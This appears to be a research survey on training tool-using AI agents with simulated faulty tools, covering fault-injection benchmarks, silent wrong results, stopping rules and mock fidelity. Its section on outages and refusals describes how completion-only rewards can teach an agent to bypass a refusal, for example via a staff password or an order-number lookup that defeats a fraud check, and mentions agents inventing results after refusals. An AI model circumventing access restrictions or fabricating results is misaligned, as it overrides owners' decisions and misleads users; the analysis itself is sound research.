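Suppose the main search is down for a whole task 10% of the time. When it's up, each call still has a 10% chance of timing out and each new wording a 60% chance of being useful. An assistant that adapts, with three calls to the main search, has a success rate of

0.9 × (1 − 0.46³) = 0.812

If it recognises the outage and turns to the archive, which succeeds half the time, the rate rises to

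0.812 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.862

The assistant usually has to infer the outage from timeouts. One timeout raises the probability that the search is down from 10% to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 53%, and a second raises it to 92%, so retrying once and then switching is a sensible rule here.

A mock can fail as often as the real search and still give the assistant little reason to learn this rule. With these figures, 19% of first calls time out. If the mock makes each call time out independently with that probability, three timeouts in a row occur in only 0.7% of tasks, and turning to the archive after them adds 0.3 percentage points instead of the 5 it adds with the real search. An assistant that never switches scores 0.864 with this mock and 0.812 with the real search.

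In Kraishan's tests, agents ended in the fault-free state 39.9% of the time when a tool had become unavailable, compared with 63.3% when nothing failed. None of the other faults, including a single timeout, clearly lowered the rate.

An agent may also have to replace one tool with several. In a transcript from *Bench2Robust*, an agent handling a shop's customer service couldn't retrieve an order's details. It switched to a tool that lists a customer's orders, but that tool returns only summaries, so the agent needed two more tools to collect the missing information and complete the exchange.

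### Failures with a known way out

Random failures make it hard to judge how well an agent responded. If the agent repeats a failed call, the next random draw determines whether the retry works, so the score reflects luck as well as judgement.

*Bench2Robust* deals with this by fixing which routes to a solution stay open before the agent starts. The developers apply the method to existing benchmarks, mostly customer-service tasks, and use three kinds of task:

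| What the software blocks | Response that fits | Can the agent complete the task? |
|---|---|---|
| No route permanently | Retry the original tool | Yes |
| One of several equivalent routes | Switch to another route | Yes |
| Every route | Stop and hand over to a person | No |

A blocked tool stays blocked for the whole task, however often the agent calls it. When a task has several equivalent routes, the software blocks one at random. If it always blocked the usual tool, an agent could learn to start with the alternative and never practise noticing a failure.

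Random faults also affect the tools that remain open. Six of the nine fault types produce a visible error: timeouts, rate limits, server errors, refused authentication, malformed responses and changed field names. In the other three, the tool silently returns missing data, outdated values or numbers that are wrong by 10% to 25%. The software injects at most five random faults per task and at most two in a row on one tool, so a working tool never looks broken for long.

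As a simplification, the simulation never executes a call that returns a visible error, so agents get no practice at checking whether a timed-out purchase went through.

### What the faults cost and what helped

The researchers tested seven models on ten sets of tasks, with and without faults. Scores were lower with faults in 69 of the 70 combinations of model and task set. The largest drop was 46.7 percentage points, from 71.9% to 25.2%, for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on a set of retail tasks. On the same tasks, the largest Qwen model lost 14.0 points and MiniMax-M2.5 lost 9.7. Chance could easily explain the one score that rose, which came from a set of only 50 tasks, and some of the smaller drops.

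These numbers come from a deliberately severe test. Each call has a 40% chance of at least one random fault, so an agent that needs ten calls would almost never finish without a fault. The researchers don't present this as an estimate of real failure rates.

They then tried two ways to improve the 4-billion-parameter model. One was to add recovery information to its instructions at run time, including a list of alternative tools, estimates of how often tasks had ended well after each kind of error, and rules such as retrying at least once before switching. The other was reinforcement learning on all three kinds of task. The model also had the recovery information during training, because without it the rollouts rarely contained a successful recovery to reinforce.

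The table gives the percentage of 402 held-out retail tasks that each version completed. The last column shows the results when the agent also had five extra tools that provided other ways to get the same data.

| Version of the 4B model | No faults | Faults | Faults, extra tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.3 | 20.1 | 31.9 |
| Original, recovery information | 65.3 | 36.9 | 43.6 |
| After reinforcement learning | 64.5 | 26.4 | 38.8 |
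| After reinforcement learning, recovery information | 63.9 | 40.8 | 45.5 |

Reinforcement learning alone raised the score with faults by 6.3 points, so training still helped after the recovery information was removed. But adding that information to the original model helped far more, and training then added only 3.9 points. Each trained model comes from a single training run, so another run could give a different gain.

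The run-time scores also benefit from feedback that a production system may not have. After each test task, the software updated its estimates based on whether the agent had succeeded. On the full set of 1,339 tasks, the original model scored 41.6% with these updates and 37.8% with fixed estimates. Most of the gain came from the rules and the list of alternatives, which raised the score from 23.2% to 33.7% without any estimates from earlier attempts. The estimates alone raised it to 24.9%.

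The advantage shrinks when faults are rarer. When 95% of calls were free of random faults, the original model completed 53.2% of the held-out tasks and the trained model with recovery information completed 62.2%. That 9-point difference is probably a better guide to ordinary use than the 22-point difference in the same test at the default fault rate.

Plain GRPO, without the recovery information, made almost no difference. On the full task set with faults, the model scored 23.2% before this training and 23.0% after it. Neither the paper nor its appendix states whether this version trained with clean or faulty tools, so the result doesn't establish that training with clean tools fails to build recovery. If the tools were faulty, the result would suggest that encountering failures isn't enough to build recovery when the agent seldom recovers from them. The score without faults also barely moved,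 from 65.3% to 64.9%, so this training may have changed the model very little. The result shows no sign that plain GRPO destroyed an existing ability to recover.

### Naming the fault

An agent may fail because it can't carry out a recovery or because it doesn't recognise which recovery the situation needs. Tian, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Function Calling*, tried to separate these explanations. They built 1,106 tasks with unreliable tools and checked that each still had a route to the right answer. The faults fall into five groups:

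- **Specification drift:** the tool no longer matches its documentation.
- **Invocation error:** software between the agent and the tool drops or changes part of the call.
- **Execution failure:** the tool times out or crashes.
- **Output drift:** the answer arrives in a different format or unit.
- **Cross-source conflict:** results from several tools are incomplete or disagree.

None of the twelve models tested solved 60% of the tasks. The best, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite, solved 51.3%, and GPT-5.4 solved 45.3%. After a first failed call, the models repeated the same tool in 44% to 76% of cases, but frequent retrying wasn't associated with high scores. Models that often switched tools also did only moderately well.

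For 200 of the tasks, the researchers gave five models another chance after a failure. In one version, the model received a hint describing the problem with the tools, and in the other it received ten more rounds of interaction and no hint. The hint raised accuracy by 25.5 to 35.5 percentage points, while the extra rounds raised it by only 3.5 to 11.5. GPT-5.4-Mini, for example, reached 84.0% with the hint and 52.0% with the extra rounds.

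The hints restored roughly 60% to 80% of the accuracy lost to the faults, so the models could complete most of the failed tasks once they were told what was wrong. Tian and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is diagnosis rather than recovery.

That conclusion may be slightly too strong. The published instructions allow an agent without hints at most one unguided retry per failed tool, so a hint may have allowed the agent to keep trying as well as explained the failure. Some hints may also have contained practical guidance, since the instructions for writing tool calls mention fields that a hint requires. Still, the large difference between the two versions suggests that a substitute should produce failures whose causes the agent can work out from what it observes.

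Newer models can do much better on simple tasks. *AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026) tested agents on an isolated copy of GitLab, a platform for managing software projects. The agents had to read some files, create an issue and write a report, using text supplied in the instructions. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol completed every recoverable task whose outcome the software recorded. Claude completed 84 of 96 runs under each of three recovery policies, and the other 12 weren't recoverable. GPT-4o mini completed 67 of the 96 with automatic recovery alone, and 82 with added information about earlier calls and advice on what to do next.

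This doesn't show that the newest models recover well without help, because software that handled some failures automatically was running in all these tests, and Gupta didn't run a comparison without it. The tasks were also small and came from a few closely related scenarios.

### Plausible results that are wrong

A silent error gives the agent no message to diagnose. *Tools Fail* (2024), an early study of the problem, gives models a calculator that returns wrong answers without warning. It also describes an object detector that mistakes a tomato for an apple and passes the error on to the tool that plans a robot's actions.

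The fault may lie outside the tool. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of a collection of scientific tools called ToolUniverse, treats silent failures as arising anywhere in the chain from agent to tool. For instance, the code that connects the archive to the research assistant might pass on only the first page of results, so the assistant would see an incomplete list even though the archive was working correctly.

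Tao and Yin (2026), in *When Tools Silently Lie*, measured how often agents accept such errors. In their main example, an agent has to find the store with the highest revenue. The correct result is Store B, with $450,000, but the agent receives Store A with the same amount. Checking whether the amount is reasonable doesn't reveal the error, because the amount is right. The agent has to check the original table, which the researchers left unchanged, to see which store the figure belongs to.

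Across 118 tasks and three software frameworks, wrong results like this lowered a GPT agent's success rate by 26 to 39 percentage points. The agent did well in all three frameworks without the errors, and in one its success rate fell from 99% to 67% when they were added. The drop would probably have been larger if every run had included an error, but in 14% to 26% of runs the agent never made a call whose result would have been altered.

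Checking a result again helps only if the check can reach better information than the first attempt did. Running the task again was often enough when only the first result was wrong. But when the software could also corrupt later results, some agents checked the answer, received more bad evidence and kept the wrong conclusion.

In *Bench2Robust*, repeating a call after a simulated silent error runs the tool again, and the new result has a 60% chance of being free of random faults. An agent can learn from this to call the same tool twice. That won't help with the outdated web page that names the wrong lighthouse engineer, because the page will still be outdated the second time. To practise doubting results usefully, the assistant needs an error that persists when it repeats the call and another source that can expose the error.

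Even then, the assistant has to decide which source to believe. Suppose the main search gives a wrong date in 5% of tasks and the archive in 1%, independently of each other. If they disagree, the main search is wrong about 84% of the time:

(0.05 × 0.99) / (0.05 × 0.99 + 0.95 × 0.01) = 0.84

If the main search and the archive were each wrong 5% of the time, then when they disagreed, each would be equally likely to be right, and the assistant would have reason to look for a third source. If both had copied the same faulty report, they would agree, and comparing them would not reveal the error. A mock in which the archive is always right would teach the assistant to trust the archive blindly instead of the main search.

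A general instruction to be careful may not help much. Kraishan added a line asking two versions of a Claude model to check after every call whether the result was what they expected. With silent errors, the share of trials in which they treated the result as a problem went from 60.6% to 59.6%. Models that reason at length before acting had about the same overall recovery as related models that don't. Across all the faults, the share of faulty results they treated as problems was 9.3 percentage points lower, but they changed their next action more often, by 10.4 points.

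Advice about recovery can even make results worse. In *Bench2Robust*, the recovery information improved the original model's results for all six visible errors, but the model's success rate for plausible wrong values fell from 33.8% to 29.2%. With the same information, the rate after reinforcement learning was 39.8%. These are single estimates, so the decline may be chance. But the information mostly helps an agent choose between retrying and switching tools, which is of little use if it hasn't noticed a problem.

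### Stopping when no route is left

Sometimes an agent should report that the task can't be completed. If the reward depends only on matching the reference answer, this report earns 0. A guess that is right 5% of the time earns 0.05 on average, so training favours guessing.

If the research assistant earned 0.5 for every report that it was stopping, it would do better to give up on any question it had less than a 50% chance of answering. To avoid this, a developer can decide in advance which tasks are impossible and reward stopping only on those. If a quarter of the tasks are impossible, an assistant that immediately gives up on everything earns only 0.125 on average, so it still has a reason to try.

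*Bench2Robust* has the information needed for such a reward but doesn't use it. An agent that fails a task earns up to 0.3 for the required actions it completed, whether it stops or keeps going. The reward halves if the agent makes the same call three times and drops to zero after four, which discourages the most obvious pointless repetition. But a clear report to the user earns nothing extra. The researchers left out a reward for stopping because they feared it would make agents give up too early.

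When training included impossible tasks, agents handed over to a person in 33.3% of attempts instead of 23.7%. The researchers use this rate only to monitor training, since it doesn't distinguish justified handovers from premature ones. The recovery information also told the agent when to stop, and the held-out tests contained only solvable tasks. The experiment therefore provides good evidence about retrying and switching tools, but very little about whether an agent can learn when to give up.

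The concern about premature stopping is reasonable. Gupta tested agents with a neutral reminder to continue and with advice that listed the unfinished steps and ended by telling the agent to report the task as incomplete if a required step remained blocked. GPT-4o mini completed 65.7% of its tasks with the reminder and 57.4% with the advice. The 20 cases in which it succeeded with the reminder but failed with the advice all involved a rate limit that lasted one or five seconds. The advised agent made no more calls and reported that the rate limit had prevented it from finishing.

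A newer model, GPT-6.1 Sol, made a similar mistake in a separate experiment. It did worse with the advice in 17 matched cases, all involving bursts of server errors, and better in none. The advice contained several instructions, so the one about stopping may not be the only cause. But both models seem to have treated temporary failures as permanent, and training with a tool mock that includes only permanent failures could produce the same habit.

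### Outages and refusals

If the main search is down, the research assistant can use the archive without going against anyone's wishes. A refusal is different, because someone may have decided that the assistant shouldn't have the information. If the archive returns a message that only staff may read a harbour report, the assistant can still look for the opening date in a public newspaper, but using a staff member's password or an unprotected link to get the same report would bypass the restriction.

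Outages and refusals usually have different error codes, such as 503 and 403 respectively. Code 401 means the request lacks valid credentials, which an agent can sometimes fix properly, for example by renewing an expired login it has permission to use. Besides the code, the acceptable alternatives depend on what the refusal covers and what the user has authorised.

A reward for completing the task does not depend on this difference. If the assistant receives 1 for giving the opening date, however it found the date, and 0 for reporting the restriction, training makes every successful workaround more likely. The developer may have meant to teach persistence during outages, but the assistant can learn to treat refusals as outages too.

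*Bench2Robust* blurs the distinction by including 401 and 403 errors among its random faults. An agent can recover from these by retrying the call or using another tool. According to the recovery information, it should hand over to a person only after it has exhausted both options. In tasks with an authentication error, the original model succeeded 13.5% of the time, and the trained model with recovery information 36.1%. The benchmark counts this as an improvement because the errors are artificial and nobody has refused anything.

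With real tools, switching after an error could sometimes be a security problem. One of the extra tools in the retail tasks identifies a customer by order number instead of by name or email address. Using it is sensible if a lookup by email address has crashed, but if the shop has refused the lookup because it suspects fraud, trying the order number may defeat the check. An agent trained to switch after both kinds of error would not have learned to treat them differently.

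In tests by Woo and colleagues, the coding agents that sometimes invented results after a refusal also kept sending requests. Without guidance, the two models averaged 7.7 and 3.8 requests to the service. When told in a note that neither retrying nor changing the arguments would help, each made only one.

A task-completion score can't show whether an agent handled a refusal well. Gupta included a condition that withdrew the agent's permission partway through the task, so it couldn't finish. The main comparison counted every run in this condition as a failure, although Gupta notes that stopping and reporting the refusal may have been the appropriate response. To train an agent to respond that way, a developer needs refusals that persist for the whole task, at least one forbidden route that would work, and a reward that counts using that route as a failure even when the final answer is correct.

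## Experiments that train agents with faulty tools

Training with faulty tools is worthwhile only if the agent then handles faults better than it would after the same training with clean tools. Bench2Robust's training raised its model's score in tests with faults by 6.3 points, but that training added other things besides faults. Judging such a result requires knowing which faults the researchers introduced in training and in the test, and which agent they used for comparison.

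In *Learning to Act under Noise*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) corrupted user requests and tool responses in both training and testing. Zhou and colleagues corrupted requests and tool descriptions in training but tested with failing tools. In *PALADIN*, Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues (2025) trained models to imitate written examples of recovery from tool failures rather than learn from rewards.

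### Noisy users and noisy tools

NoisyAgent, a method from Chen and colleagues, trains Qwen models with 8 and 32 billion parameters on tasks such as customer service, food delivery and travel booking. Another language model adds noise to the user messages and tool results. Simulated users make vague requests, contradict themselves or include irrelevant details, and tool calls return errors, cut-off output, wrong information or unnecessary text. The user's underlying goal stays the same, so the task should still have a solution.

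At most half of the rollouts for each task contain noise, and the update compares each rollout only with others of the same kind, noisy or clean. Suppose the research assistant succeeds in all four of its clean rollouts and in one of four noisy ones, where it recovers from a timeout. If all eight were compared together, every success would get an advantage of about +0.77, with or without a fault. With separate groups, the clean rollouts each get 0, the recovery gets +1.73 and the three noisy failures each get −0.58. Training then reinforces whatever made the recovery different from the other attempts that ran into faults.

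The closest control is an agent trained only on clean tasks with GSPO, a variant of GRPO. NoisyAgent uses the same algorithm but adds the noise in training. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent completed, averaged with equal weight over six kinds of task, and the share of its clean score that each agent keeps when the test has noise.

| Model | Training | Clean test | Noisy test | Share kept |
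|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | None | 19.3 | 14.9 | 77% |
| 8B | Clean | 28.6 | 22.1 | 77% |
| 8B | Noisy | 29.9 | 25.9 | 86% |
| 32B | None | 28.7 | 21.5 | 75% |
| 32B | Clean | 35.9 | 27.5 | 76% |
| 32B | Noisy | 37.7 | 32.1 | 85% |

In the noisy test, training with noise beat clean training by 3.8 points for the smaller model and 4.7 for the larger one.

Clean training raised scores in the noisy test by 6 to 7 points and left the share kept almost unchanged, even though these runs had no KL penalty to protect the starting model's habits. This is better evidence that clean training fails to build robustness than that it destroys robustness the model already had. However, an overall score can hide the loss of a particular habit, as it did in Lv and colleagues' tests of switching tools.

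Chen and colleagues also claim that training with noise improves scores on clean tests. Their noise-trained agents scored higher than the clean-trained ones on all six kinds of task at both model sizes, by an average of 1.3 points for the smaller model and 1.8 for the larger. They suggest that noise makes the tasks harder in a way that encourages more general reasoning. But all twelve comparisons come from two pairs of trained models, so a difference this small could disappear if the models were trained again.

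The experiment doesn't separate tool noise from user noise, so some or all of the gain could come from the agent learning to ask confused users better questions. The test noise, from a benchmark called AgentNoiseBench, falls into the same two categories as the training noise, and the research groups behind the paper and the benchmark share members. The paper's appendix lists the benchmarks that supply the test tasks as the source of the training tasks, while the main text describes newly generated ones. Any overlap between training and test tasks would have helped all the trained agents, but it would make the scores a poorer guide to performance on unfamiliar tasks.

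Some evidence suggests that the agent learned to do more than retry. On noisy retail tasks, the 8-billion-parameter agent completed more tasks than the clean-trained agent while making fewer tool calls per attempt (11.4 versus 13.7). In one transcript, a customer wants to return a keyboard and a mouse, and the tools intermittently return rate-limit errors and corrupted fields. The untrained model finds both orders and gets the customer's confirmation, but then starts recommending desk lamps and never processes the return. The trained agent completes the return. The researchers found the same pattern in 78% of the 23 retail tasks that only the trained agent completed. However, this comparison was with the untrained model, so ordinary training on clean tasks might also have fixed the problem.

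### Varying the conditions in training

Both groups drew on domain randomisation, a method from robotics. Before each training episode, the simulator randomly picks settings such as surface textures, masses, friction and sensor noise from a wide range, so that real conditions are less likely to fall outside what the policy has practised. Josh Tobin and colleagues used the term in the title of a 2017 paper on moving neural networks from simulation to the real world. A 2019 project that trained a robot hand to solve a Rubik's Cube widened the ranges as the policy improved.

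Varying the settings between episodes can teach an agent something that a fixed average can't, just as the research assistant learns to switch tools from outages that last a whole task but not from scattered timeouts. Suppose the main search drops 5% of calls in half of the episodes and 60% in the other half, and every call that gets through answers the question. After two timeouts in a row, the next call has only about a 40% chance of getting through, so an archive that answers half of all questions is the better choice. If every episode used the average drop rate of 32.5%, the next call would still have a 67.5% chance, and the assistant should keep repeating the call.

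In a simpler experiment, Zhou and colleagues damaged each of ToolRL's 4,000 training examples in one of 16 ways, drawn evenly. These included typos in the request, reworded tool descriptions, extra tools with duplicate names, and misleading labels about a tool's cost or speed. They also made a second set with only about half of the examples damaged. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on each set and compared the results with the published ToolRL model, which was trained the same way on clean examples.

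Neither version included tool failures, partly because a fixed example can't respond to the model's calls. Leaving failures out also let the researchers test whether practice with other damage carries over to failing tools. The table gives the share of tests in which each model made a correct call after its first call returned an error.

| Error | Untrained | Clean | Half damaged | Fully damaged |
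|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 0.543 | 0.477 | 0.558 | 0.548 |
| Rate limit | 0.191 | 0.070 | 0.191 | 0.191 |
| Rejected credentials | 0.196 | 0.106 | 0.211 | 0.216 |
| Server error | 0.397 | 0.337 | 0.492 | 0.472 |
| Malformed response | 0.543 | 0.568 | 0.608 | 0.593 |
| Schema mismatch | 0.357 | 0.382 | 0.497 | 0.452 |
| Average | 0.371 | 0.323 | 0.426 | 0.412 |

Some robustness carried over. The model trained on fully damaged examples recovered 8.9 percentage points more often than the clean-trained one. Its lead over the untrained model was only 4.1 points and came from errors other than timeouts, rate limits and rejected credentials. On those three, the two models did about equally well, so the damaged examples seem to have prevented the decline that came with clean training without building much new ability. Each figure has an uncertainty of roughly ±0.07.

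Zhou and colleagues attribute the carry-over to persistence. In 1,194 tests with errors, the clean-trained model made no second call in 380, compared with 240 for the fully damaged version. The fully damaged version therefore made a second call in 140 more tests, a net increase of 106 correct calls and 34 wrong ones. But the scoring counts stopping as a failure even after rejected credentials, so it rewards persistence without measuring whether the model can tell when to persist.

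In a further experiment, the researchers trained the model on other kinds of damage, left out misleading cost and speed labels, and then tested it on those labels. Its accuracy was 23.0%, compared with 18.8% after clean training and 30.3% when a training set of the same size included the labels. Training on other damage achieved only about a third of the gain from training on the labels themselves, and tool failures might follow a similar pattern.

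### Copying a recovery or discovering one

Reinforcement learning can make a recovery more likely only after the agent has tried it. If the research assistant recovers from a timeout 1% of the time, a group of eight rollouts with timeouts has only about an 8% chance of containing a recovery. Imitation doesn't have this problem, because the example contains the recovery and training makes it more likely from the start.

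PALADIN relies on imitation. Vuddanti and colleagues started with tasks from ToolBench, a large collection of tool-use problems and transcripts, and added failures such as timeouts, server errors and broken output. They cut each transcript at the first failure and had GPT-5 write the rest, using a dictionary of over 50 failure types and suitable responses. This produced more than 50,000 transcripts, about 80% with a failure and 20% without one. They then fine-tuned four models to minimise

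L = L_SFT + λ × L_rec

where L_SFT is the usual loss for imitating a transcript, and L_rec is the same loss counted only on the recovery steps. A larger λ makes those steps matter more.

Developers can also use imitation to teach a different response to each error. The PALADIN dictionary recommends waiting after a rate-limit error but stopping and reporting the problem after a 403 refusal. Zhou and colleagues' scoring doesn't make this distinction.

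The drawback of training on a teacher's transcripts is that the model learns from the teacher's attempts instead of its own. It may reach situations that no transcript covers, and it gets no feedback on whether a copied recovery works there. Reinforcement learning tests the agent's own recoveries and can favour a shorter route than the teacher's, but it will also favour any shortcut that the substitute tool allows.

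PALADIN's headline results reflect both training and extra help at run time. When a tool fails, the agent looks up the most similar case in a bank of more than 55 failures and follows the recommended response. The table separates the effect of training from the effect of this lookup by giving the percentage of failures from which each agent recovered. The agent in the "successes only" column learned from ToolBench transcripts of successful attempts.

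| Model | Untrained | Successes only | Recoveries, no lookup | Recoveries, lookup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.8 | 49.2 | 48.6 | 79.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 23.8 | 32.8 | 61.4 | 89.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 37.7 | 33.5 | 73.3 | 94.7 |
| AM-Thinking-V1 | 49.9 | 51.4 | 81.2 | 96.1 |

Without the lookup, training on recoveries beat training on successes by 29 to 40 points for three of the models and made no difference for Llama. The lookup added another 15 to 31 points. Even without the lookup, the comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because GPT-5 wrote the recovery transcripts, and its transcripts may be better training data than the ToolBench ones regardless of the recoveries.

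In the "successes only" column, imitating successful transcripts improved recovery for three models, substantially for Llama, and lowered it slightly for Qwen. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, imitating clean examples nearly eliminated recovery. The two studies used different examples and scoring, so comparing them doesn't show why the results differ, but clean training evidently doesn't always destroy recovery.

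### How many faults, and when

Suppose the research assistant needs ten calls for a task, and each call has the same independent chance of a fault. The task succeeds if the assistant recovers from every fault and fails otherwise. The table shows how often a group of eight rollouts has the mix of successes and failures that GRPO needs, for an assistant that recovers from 30% of faults and one that recovers from 80%.

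| Chance of a fault per call | Rollouts that succeed, 30% recovery | Mixed groups, 30% recovery | Mixed groups, 80% recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 93% | 43% | 15% |
| 5% | 70% | 94% | 55% |
| 20% | 22% | 86% | 96% |
| 50% | 1% | 10% | 97% |

When faults are rare, most rollouts contain none, so the assistant gets little practice at recovering. When half of all calls fail, the weaker assistant almost never finishes a task, so training has almost no successes to reinforce. The stronger assistant learns most from fault rates that are too high for the weaker one, which supports adding faults gradually.

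NoisyAgent adjusts the amount of noise automatically. Training starts without noise, and the software tracks the difference between the success rates of clean and noisy rollouts. When the difference falls below 5 percentage points, the software makes the noise more severe and adds it to more rollouts.

A small difference between success rates with and without noise doesn't always mean the agent has adapted. On travel tasks, the untrained 8-billion-parameter model succeeded 1.75% of the time without noise and 0.75% with it. If the software had measured only those tasks, it would have increased the noise for an agent that could hardly do them. A safer rule would also require a minimum success rate.

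Chen and colleagues tested the amount and the order of noise on food-delivery tasks with the smaller model:

| Training | Clean test | Noisy test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.75 | 11.75 |
| No noise | 21.25 | 16.00 |
| Noise in every rollout | 14.75 | 13.25 |
| Noise in some rollouts, fixed difficulty | 21.50 | 20.00 |
| Noise in some rollouts, rising difficulty | 22.25 | 21.50 |

When every rollout contained noise, the agent did only slightly better than the untrained model, even when tested without noise. It seems to have had too few successes to learn the basic task, and keeping some rollouts free of noise fixed this.

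The order mattered much less. Rising difficulty added 1.5 points in the noisy test. The scores suggest that the set has 100 tasks with four attempts each, and if so, the gain is six more successes. The paper doesn't state how severe the fixed noise was, so the two runs may have differed in the total amount of noise as well as its order. The comparison of rising and constant noise in *ZeroSearch* had the same problem.

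Zhou and colleagues' model trained entirely on damaged examples scored 0.643 on clean tests, about the same as the clean-trained model's 0.638, which seems to contradict the finding that damage everywhere prevents learning. But with a typing error or a duplicate tool, their agent could still make the right call in a single step, and their reward gave partial credit for the format, the tool name and the parameters. Chen and colleagues' agents could take up to 100 turns and had to get through all the noise to complete a task. Whether damage prevents learning therefore depends on how often the agent still succeeds, and the share of damaged examples alone isn't a good measure of dose.

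Training on fully damaged examples gave better results than training on half-damaged ones when tool labels were misleading, but the results were almost the same for tool errors.

### Small models and artificial faults

The models in these studies have between 3 and 32 billion parameters. The same training might help newer commercial models less, because they already recover from many simple faults, as in Gupta's GitLab tests. It could also help them more, because reinforcement learning can strengthen the recoveries an agent already makes some of the time.

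The faults are much more predictable than those of production tools. Zhou and colleagues always return one of six fixed messages after the first call, and never after later calls. In PALADIN's tests, GPT-5 simulates the tools and grades the agent. GPT-5 also wrote the recoveries that the agent was trained on, so an agent could score well by writing recoveries in a style that GPT-5 grades highly. None of the three studies tests its agents on live services with naturally occurring faults.

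Vuddanti and colleagues report that PALADIN also handles errors missing from its dictionary. But the recovery rates reported for those errors match the main results for all four models after rounding, so the rates provide little separate evidence. The paper also gives two task success rates for the Gemma agent, 78.38% and 87.4%, which looks like a copying error.

Repeated testing can't make up for few training runs. Chen and colleagues tested each agent four times, and Zhou and colleagues calculated their uncertainty by resampling the test questions. Both methods measure how much a score depends on the test, but not how much it would change if the researchers trained the agent again. Reinforcement learning can produce quite different behavior from the same settings, as in the Search-R1 runs with empty results. Several training runs with each kind of tool would provide much stronger evidence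 for differences of four or five points.

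## Deciding which observations, failures and limits to reproduce

A mock search tool could copy many details of the real service, such as the layout of its snippets and the length of its outages. Copying them all would take a lot of work, and most don't affect what an agent learns. A developer should reproduce a detail if leaving it out changes which of two plausible policies scores higher.

With the real search tool, a policy that adapts its queries scores higher than one that repeats them, but with a mock that returns random results, the two tie. The tie counts as a change in ranking because training can't favour the better policy when both score the same. The mock therefore has to make its results depend on the query's wording.

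By contrast, factual errors in the substitute don't need correcting. If all its pages and the reference answer give the lighthouse's opening year as 1874 instead of 1871, every policy gets the same score as it would with the correct year.

This rule is narrower than the usual idea of fidelity. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, recommends that an environment "work in a way that resembles the target setting", but resemblance doesn't show which differences matter. In *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated*, a language model rated 100 simulated attempts from 1 to 5, giving averages of 3.77 for tool simulation and 3.88 for overall fidelity. A fixed mock with tidy, believable snippets might earn similar ratings, even though it can't distinguish an assistant that searches once from one that adapts.

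A substitute can also superficially resemble the real thing but get the important decision wrong. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) compares simulated shoppers with real purchase records and finds that the distortion is concentrated among people who didn't buy. A sales agent trained on these simulations may get little practice with customers who leave, even if the conversations sound natural.

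### Value equivalence

Reinforcement learning has a more exact version of this idea. In model-based reinforcement learning, an agent learns a model that predicts the next situation and the reward for each action, and uses it to plan. Researchers usually train the model to predict these as accurately as possible. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the model only needs to predict value correctly, and only for the policies and value functions that planning will use. A value function, *v*, gives each situation a number, usually the total reward an agent can expect from there.

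Their definition uses the Bellman operator:

T_π[v](s) = E[r(s, A) + γ v(S′)]

Here *s* is the current situation, *A* is the action that policy π chooses, *r* is the immediate reward and *S′* is the next situation. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. A situation is worth the immediate reward plus the discounted worth of the next situation. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of value functions if this calculation gives the same result in both models for every pairing of a policy with a value function from those sets.

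Suppose the assistant has just received a useless result and has one call left. A useful result is worth 1 and anything else 0, with no discounting. With the real search, rewording the query is worth 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 and repeating it is worth 0. With the random mock, both are worth 0.54. The mock is therefore value equivalent to the real search for a policy that rewords, but not for one that repeats. A developer who tested the mock only with agents that reword would find no gap.

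Grimm and colleagues prove that adding policies and value functions to the list shrinks the set of acceptable models until only a perfect copy of the environment remains. A short list leaves the developer more models to choose from, so they can pick the one that needs the fewest resources.

The researchers tested the idea on small tasks such as moving through four rooms and balancing a pole on a cart. Using data from the same random moves, they fitted one model for predictive accuracy and another for value equivalence, learned a policy with each, and ran both policies in the actual task. The value-equivalent models generally produced better policies, especially when the researchers limited how complex a model could be. Developers with two weeks to build a substitute for a real tool face a similar limit on its complexity.

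The later paper *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) relaxes the condition, requiring only that the model give each policy the right total value. Features that don't affect any policy's value, such as the background of an image, can then behave in any way. If the values are right for every policy that always takes the same action in the same situation, the best policy in the model is also the best in reality.

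This guarantee can fail if the list leaves out the best policy. Suppose that in each task, a mock makes all queries work with 60% probability and otherwise makes them all fail. Searching once scores 0.540 and repeating scores 0.599, the same as with the real search. But adapting also scores 0.599, compared with 0.903 with the real search. A developer who checked only the two policies that current agents follow would find no difference between the mock and the real search, yet training with the mock would not reward rewording queries over repeating them.

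### Where the principle is hard to apply

Nobody has a complete list of the relevant policies in advance. Grimm and colleagues raise this problem and suggest using the agent's limits to narrow the list, since a model of the environment doesn't have to be right about policies the agent can't represent. This narrows the list less for a language model, which can represent an enormous range of policies. A developer can instead collect plausible policies from the starting model's transcripts, from failed production tasks and from what a competent person would do.

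Training also produces policies that nobody anticipated. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026), a paper about robots and similar systems, warns that planners "actively seek out regions where the model is overoptimistic". A model that is more accurate on average may still fail in those regions. For example, if the simulated archive returns the right report for an empty query, the assistant may learn to send empty queries. Developers therefore have to read transcripts during training and add new policies to the list as they appear.

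Developers need the real tool to check a policy's value. If they run two policies on 400 live tasks each, the difference in success rates is uncertain by about 6 or 7 percentage points. That is precise enough to confirm that rewording works better than repeating, but not to confirm a 5-point gain from using the archive.

The theory also assumes that the agent has a full description of its situation. But the assistant receives only text, and the same timeout message can come from a brief fault or a long outage, so the developer has to compare policies over whole histories of calls rather than single messages.

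### From behaviours to features

Starting with the behaviours the agent needs in production is easier than starting with a list of the tool's features. For each behaviour, the developer writes down the observation that triggers it, the choices open to the agent, and the consequence that separates a good choice from a bad one.

| Behaviour | Triggering observation | Choices | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
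| Rewriting a query | Five pages about the hotel | Repeat, reword or answer anyway | Only a better query finds the lighthouse |
| Retrying | "Request timed out" | Repeat, switch or stop | A repeated call usually works |
| Using the archive | A second timeout in a row | Keep trying, switch or stop | The main search stays down, while the archive may have the answer |
| Checking a date | An old page gives a year | Accept it or compare sources | The page may be wrong, and the archive can expose the error |
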